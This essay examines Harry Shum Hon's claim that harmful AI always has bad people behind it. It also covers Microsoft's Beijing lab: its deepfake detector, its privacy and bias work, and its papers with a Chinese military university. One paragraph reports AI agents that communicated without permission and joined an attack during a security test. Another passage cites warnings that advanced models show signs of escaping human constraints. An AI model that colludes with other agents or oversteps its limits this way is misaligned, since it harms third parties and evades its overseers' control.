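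None of this makes the model responsible. The company can still answer for the damage, because it chose the data and decided to use the result. Whoever is answerable must explain the harm, pay for it or put it right, even if they neither intended it nor understood how it happened. Hon confused the question of who is answerable with the question of what caused the harm, so he moved too easily from "people must answer for it" to "a bad person did it".

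Irwin King, a computer scientist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), holds a version of Hon's view that corrects its mistake by allowing for plain error. In CUHK's *Trust in a higher intelligence* (2026), he accepts that AI can give wrong answers and says that malice plays no part in its decisions. He still believes that humans ultimately determine whether a system acts ethically, reliably and truthfully.

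Bryson (2025), a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, reached much the same conclusion from nearly the opposite premise. For a talk in Hong Kong, she described AI as capable of "autonomous" action, meaning action that responds to context. She argued that responsibility must stay with people who have the power to act, because AI systems cannot be held to account and do not reliably respond to incentives such as those of the justice system. Her argument is stronger than Hon's because it does not depend on his premise that machines are like dead horses.

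Some Chinese scholars have moved away from the idea of AI as a tool. In *The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Luo and Li argue that AI has gone from an instrument to a "quasi-subject" that shapes how people think and behave morally, and they want an ethics of responsibility that is not centred on humans alone. Yet their remedies include designing systems around ethical values and involving many parties in governance. People would have to do both, so the practical duties still fall largely to the people Hon held responsible.

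### The agents of 2026

Hon's premise that algorithms always come from people no longer holds. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams proved that computers can solve 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, faster than a standard assumption in computer science had allowed. An internal model at the AI company Anthropic produced the proof, according to a note by Vassilevska Williams that month, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

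Hon had not ruled out AI writing its own algorithms. In late 2019 he said that "maybe one day" someone would work out how, though he didn't see it happening at the time. People also built the Anthropic model, so the proof does not weaken the case for holding people responsible. But it does mean regulators can't assume that a person thought of a method before a machine used it.

His dismissal of machines going rogue has held up less well. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had communicated without permission during a security test and joined an attack on another company.

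Hon's defenders can fairly reply that people built those agents and put them to work. California sued OpenAI, not the agents, over the attack, as the Los Angeles Times (November 2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. But the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, and this claim of carelessness could succeed without anyone finding a "bad human designer". To judge whether the safeguards were adequate, the court would also have to look closely at what the agents could do.

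The fear that Hon associated with *Terminator 2* is now taken seriously in Beijing. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November 2026 essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival. Hon told his interviewers that such worries were as old as the computer, and cited a 1950 Time cover story on whether machines would replace people. But an old worry can still be justified, and the Qiushi essay points to the behaviour of existing systems.

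### What Hon has said since 2022

Only one statement by Hon since 2022 has been found, the abstract of a talk at National Taiwan University in Taipei on 16 July 2026. In *AI+HI*, Hon (2026) kept his old formula but changed what he put on each side of it. He wrote that AI is turning from a tool that generates content into agents that can "plan, act, use tools, and learn through feedback", and that it is taking over more computation, perception and cognition.

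Hon lists "judgment, taste, responsibility, context, and wisdom" as what people keep. The list omits creativity, which he had made the test of intelligence at Boao in 2018. He may have covered it in the talk, but he would have good reason to drop it if AI does more of the thinking.

In 2018 Hon gave responsibility as his reason for regulating people, but in the abstract he describes it as one of the human strengths that become more valuable as AI improves. His advice there is for business leaders who need to redesign their companies, and he does not mention regulation, misuse, privacy or fairness. He has a business interest in the subject, since Microsoft's current biography lists him as a board member of two chip companies, MediaTek and Ambarella.

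No Chinese essay by Hon on these themes has turned up, in simplified or traditional characters. One may exist, since he gave the co-evolution talk more than once and Microsoft translated his 2019 graduation speech for Chinese readers.

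## What Microsoft's Beijing laboratory did, and the dispute over its work in China

While Hon ran the Beijing laboratory, its researchers developed a way to detect faked faces, in direct response to misuse. Some of its researchers also wrote papers with co-authors from a Chinese military university, which led American critics to accuse Microsoft of helping Chinese surveillance. Most of the laboratory's best-documented work on privacy, explanation and bias came after Hon handed over to Lidong Zhou in July 2021. No source shows Hon directing any of this research himself, so he can be credited or blamed only as the person in charge.

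### Detecting manipulated faces

*Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (2019) describes a method for spotting pictures in which someone has swapped or altered a face. Six of its authors gave Microsoft addresses and one gave a Peking University address, and Hon is not among them. The researchers worried that people would use forged images maliciously, a kind of misuse Hon never brought up in his interviews.

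Face-forging software typically finds the face in a picture, makes a new face, and blends it into the picture. Most detectors at the time looked for flaws left by making the new face, so they did badly on forgeries from software they had not been trained on. Face X-ray looks for the seam left by the blending. Every photograph has faint, regular marks from the camera's sensor and from compression, and these marks change where two photographs meet.

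The researchers described the blending with a mask, M, that gives each pixel a value from 0 (all background) to 1 (all new face). They defined the pixel's X-ray value as B = 4M(1 − M), which is 0 when M is 0 or 1 and rises to 1 when M is 0.5, so only the blurred edge of the new face appears in the X-ray. A genuine photograph should produce a blank image. One neural network learns to predict the X-ray from a picture, and a second, much simpler one converts this into a probability that the picture is forged.

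Training needed no actual forgeries. The researchers took a real face, found another with similarly placed features, and blended the two themselves, so they knew exactly where the seam was.

They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random fake above a random genuine image, so guessing would score 50 percent. Xception, a leading detector, scored 99.4 percent on the kind of forgery it had trained on but only 49.1 percent on another kind. Face X-ray scored above 98 percent on all four kinds after training only on blended real faces. Much of the improvement came from the training images, since Xception also reached 95.9 percent overall when it trained on the same blended faces.

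Newer collections of fakes were much harder:

| Detector | Training images | Google's DFD | Deepfake Detection Challenge | Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | Known forgeries | 87.9% | 49.0% | 36.2% |
| Face X-ray | Blended real faces | 93.5% | 71.2% | 74.8% |
| Face X-ray | Both | 95.4% | 80.9% | 80.6% |

These scores can make the detector seem more reliable than it is. On Celeb-DF, the version trained only on blended faces misclassified about 31 percent of images when set to miss fakes and flag real ones as fake at equal rates. That is far too unreliable to determine whether a particular video is genuine.

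The researchers acknowledged the method's limits. Heavy compression, which is common online, cut one overall score from 87 to 62 percent. The method might also fail on an entirely synthetic image, which has no seam. The researchers thought a realistic fake of someone in a chosen setting would still need blending, but software can now generate whole scenes without it.

### Privacy, explanations and bias

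Xing Xie, a senior research manager at the laboratory, presented its responsible AI research at an online workshop on 24 October 2022. In *Responsible AI Research at Microsoft Research Asia*, he showed Microsoft's principles and then presented projects under privacy, transparency and ethics. Microsoft Research Asia's *Responsible AI Workshop* (2022) lists Zhou for the opening remarks and does not list Hon as a speaker. Xie's presentation is the clearest link between the principles and the laboratory's research, and it came 15 months after Hon stopped running the laboratory.

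The privacy work used federated learning, in which people's own devices train a shared model and send back adjustments instead of personal data. A typical news recommendation model has 110.7 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which is a lot for a phone. Of these, 110 million represent the articles, which are not private, so the researchers moved them to a server. The remaining 0.7 million, which represent the reader, stayed on the device.

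Two other projects addressed the black-box problem, on which Hon had seen no significant progress in 2018. In one, the user decides how many explanations to read, and the method sorts a model's decisions into that many groups, each explained by a simple formula. The other builds a model that gives its reasons as logical rules, such as rating a review positive because it contains "awesome" and "tasty". With an earlier method, people could not guess the model's prediction from more than 30 percent of its explanations, because these might cite words like "is" and "an". This is real progress, but a rule about words in a review is still far from explaining a tumour diagnosis, Hon's example.

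Xie was also much more specific about fairness than Hon had been. He showed sentences in which GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, described a woman as a housekeeper, a white person as a teacher and a black person as a criminal. His team proposed correcting toxic and biased language as the model generates text, without retraining it.

Some of this work overlaps with Hon's time in charge. The paper on grouped explanations appeared at a conference in August 2021, a month after the handover, so its authors must have done most of the research under him. The paper on news recommendation came out that November, and the other projects described here date from 2022.

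Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, a guest at the workshop, argued that engineers should not decide which values AI follows, and wanted people to define those values separately from the model. Hon had told graduates in 2019 that technology reflects its makers' values. That is a reason for the makers to be careful, but Fung wanted them to have less say. Another speaker, Jonathan Zhu of City University of Hong Kong, wanted evaluations done independently of the staff responsible for a product. By that standard, the laboratory's papers are little evidence of how responsibly Microsoft's products behaved.

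The workshop is the earliest of seven events that Microsoft Research Asia lists for Societal AI, a project on AI's effects on people and society. Two of the seven took place in Beijing in 2024, and one in May 2026 was about how an AI system should respond when honesty conflicts with kindness. All seven took place after Hon left the laboratory's top job.

### The papers with a military university

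In April 2019 the Financial Times reported that researchers at Hon's laboratory had written three papers with authors affiliated with the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which answers to China's top military body. The papers came out between March and November 2018, when Hon was in charge. The full report is available in The Irish Times as *Microsoft worked with Chinese military university on AI*.

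One paper described how to reconstruct a person's surroundings from an image of their face. Pedro Domingos, an AI professor at the University of Washington, said an intelligence agency could use this to learn where someone was, even if the person had not realised the photograph revealed this. Another paper was about machine reading, which Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security said could help the government censor text on a large scale. The newspaper also reported that Microsoft ran technology clubs for students at NUDT and two other universities with military links.

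AFP's follow-up article, *Microsoft's work with Chinese military university raises eyebrows* (Inquirer Technology, 2019), quoted Helena Legarda of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, who said the methods "could very well be contributing" to the repression of minorities in Xinjiang. Senator Marco Rubio called Microsoft "complicit", according to Coda Story.

The critics had good evidence of collaboration and plausible examples of harm, but none of these reports identified a Chinese agency that had used the papers. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, objected in 2019 that the reports did not link to the papers, as he recalled in ChinAI's *Microsoft Research Asia Stops Recruiting Interns from Chinese Universities*. He also thought the reports ignored the possibility that the United States gained more from the laboratory than it lost through leaks.

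Microsoft replied that its researchers did fundamental research with leading scholars from around the world. It said the work was "guided by our principles", complied with the law, and was public "to ensure transparency". It did not say whether it meant its six AI principles, in which transparency means explaining a system's decisions. Publishing a method is a different kind of transparency, and it doesn't help a person whom the police identify using that method.

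No reply by Hon has been found, although the Chinese press may have printed one. He mentioned privacy in his graduation speech the next month, but only in general terms.

Other critics focused on the people the laboratory trained. Synced (2019) reported that over two decades it had taught more than 500 interns in language processing alone, and that people called it the "Whampoa Academy" of AI, after a famous Chinese military school. Some of its researchers helped found Megvii, a facial recognition company that has contributed to China's surveillance system. The Dispatch's opinion piece *Microsoft Issues Warning About Chinese AI That Microsoft Helped Create* adds that former members of the laboratory built the messaging app WeChat at Tencent. Microsoft, by contrast, published an article in which one of its own people called the alumni network "one of our greatest contributions to Chinese R&D".

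Both sides are describing the same thing. But the argument about alumni is weaker than the one about co-authors, because a laboratory has much less control over what someone it taught computer vision builds ten years later than over whom it writes papers with today.

### Why published research is a hard case

On a Microsoft Research podcast released on 7 November 2018, around the time the last of the three papers appeared, Hon claimed that bad machines have bad people behind them. If a Chinese agency used the face paper to track down a dissident, there would be a person to blame, as Hon said, but his advice to regulate people would not help much. The agency would work for the government that writes and enforces China's laws, and American regulators could not easily act against it. They could act against Microsoft, but its researchers might have meant no harm and could not take back a method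 that others had already read.

Banning joint papers would only partly solve this. Andy Chun of City University of Hong Kong told AFP that such papers show the rest of the world how to replicate the results, so NUDT could use the results without having co-written the paper. A ban would mainly stop researchers from helping each other in person.

A government or company could instead restrict what researchers study or publish. It would still be regulating people, but it would have to judge the technology to decide what to restrict, which is difficult with early research. Yu Zhou, a professor at Vassar College, told AFP that the laboratory tended to work on long-term projects without immediate applications. That makes any one paper less dangerous but its eventual uses harder to foresee.

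Secrecy has drawbacks too. Publishing "Face X-ray" showed forgers which seam to hide, and the researchers expected an arms race, but it also gave everyone else a way to look for that seam.

### Microsoft's limits on the laboratory

Microsoft eventually restricted both subjects and partners. In 2022 Chinese students learned that the laboratory had stopped taking interns from the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities close to the defence industry, and from some others under American export restrictions. Ding found conflicting accounts of when this began. Some people online dated it to the second half of 2021, but a former employee, Guolin Ke, traced it to the 2019 controversy. If Ke is right, the laboratory adopted the rule under Hon, and it is the closest thing to a response from his time in charge. If the later date is right, the laboratory probably adopted it under Zhou.

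Microsoft told the New York Times that the laboratory had restrictions on work related to quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media, and that the company would not hire or work with people from universities affiliated with China's military (Weise, Metz and McCabe, 2024, *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China*). Other sources told the newspaper that Microsoft had kept researchers in China off the small teams with early access to GPT-4. A new outpost in Vancouver had no such limits.

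Under these rules, Microsoft judged risk by the research topic and the partner's employer, not by whether a researcher had bad intentions. This is cruder than Hon's idea but much easier to check.

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, said there had been "no discussion or advocacy" about closing the laboratory. The reporters' sources said the idea had come up, though Microsoft's leaders wanted to keep the laboratory open. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Beijing AI Lab Faces Mounting Pressure Amid US-China Tech War* reported that Senator Josh Hawley advised Microsoft to "shut it down".

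*Microsoft in China*, an undated report by the consultancy Horizon Advisory, argues that the limits did not work. It lists ten papers on facial recognition or synthetic media that the laboratory's researchers had co-written since March 2024. Nine had co-authors from Beihang University, the Harbin Institute of Technology or the University of Science and Technology of China, all three of which are under American restrictions.

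This evidence seriously challenges Microsoft's account, though less than it first appears to. The New York Times had reported restrictions on these subjects, but Horizon Advisory treats them as a ban. Papers can come out long after the research, so some of the work may predate the rules. The third university is not one of the Seven Sons, so working with a co-author from there would not clearly break a rule about military universities. One of the ten papers is about speech and another is about "responsible" image generation. Horizon Advisory also cites the Times article under the wrong title.

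The most worrying paper on the list is about recognising the same person across different cameras. Horizon Advisory quotes a separate Chinese paper from 2022, co-written by one of the laboratory's researchers, that calls this technique "a key link in intelligent video surveillance systems". Surveillance was therefore a foreseeable use of the research. Both papers came out after Hon had stepped down as head of the laboratory.

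### The dispute in 2026

The legal basis of Microsoft's 2019 defence is now less secure. American export rules have long exempted "fundamental research", the phrase the company used then, from limits on sharing technology with foreigners. In March 2026, Mayer Brown warned in *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* that the government might be narrowing this exemption for projects or partners that pose a higher security risk.

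Microsoft has also been shrinking in China. AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026), a Reuters report, found that at least 15 of Microsoft's branches and joint ventures there had closed in five years, and that the company had considered leaving in 2023. It stayed partly to keep access to Chinese engineers and partly because it earned good money from Chinese companies with business abroad, such as TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The laboratory remains open and has grown elsewhere. Its Singapore branch marked its first year in September, according to Microsoft Research's *Singapore lab builds connections, drives frontier research in year one* (2026).

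The latest criticism is about sales. On 18 November 2026, after reports that Microsoft might give ByteDance access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, the US House Select Committee on the CCP asked the company for a briefing. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said in *Moolenaar* (2026) that American companies should not be "playing both sides" of the AI race. Microsoft can control who uses the models more easily than who uses a published paper, because it knows its customer and can cut off access. It would still have to find out what ByteDance was doing with the models.
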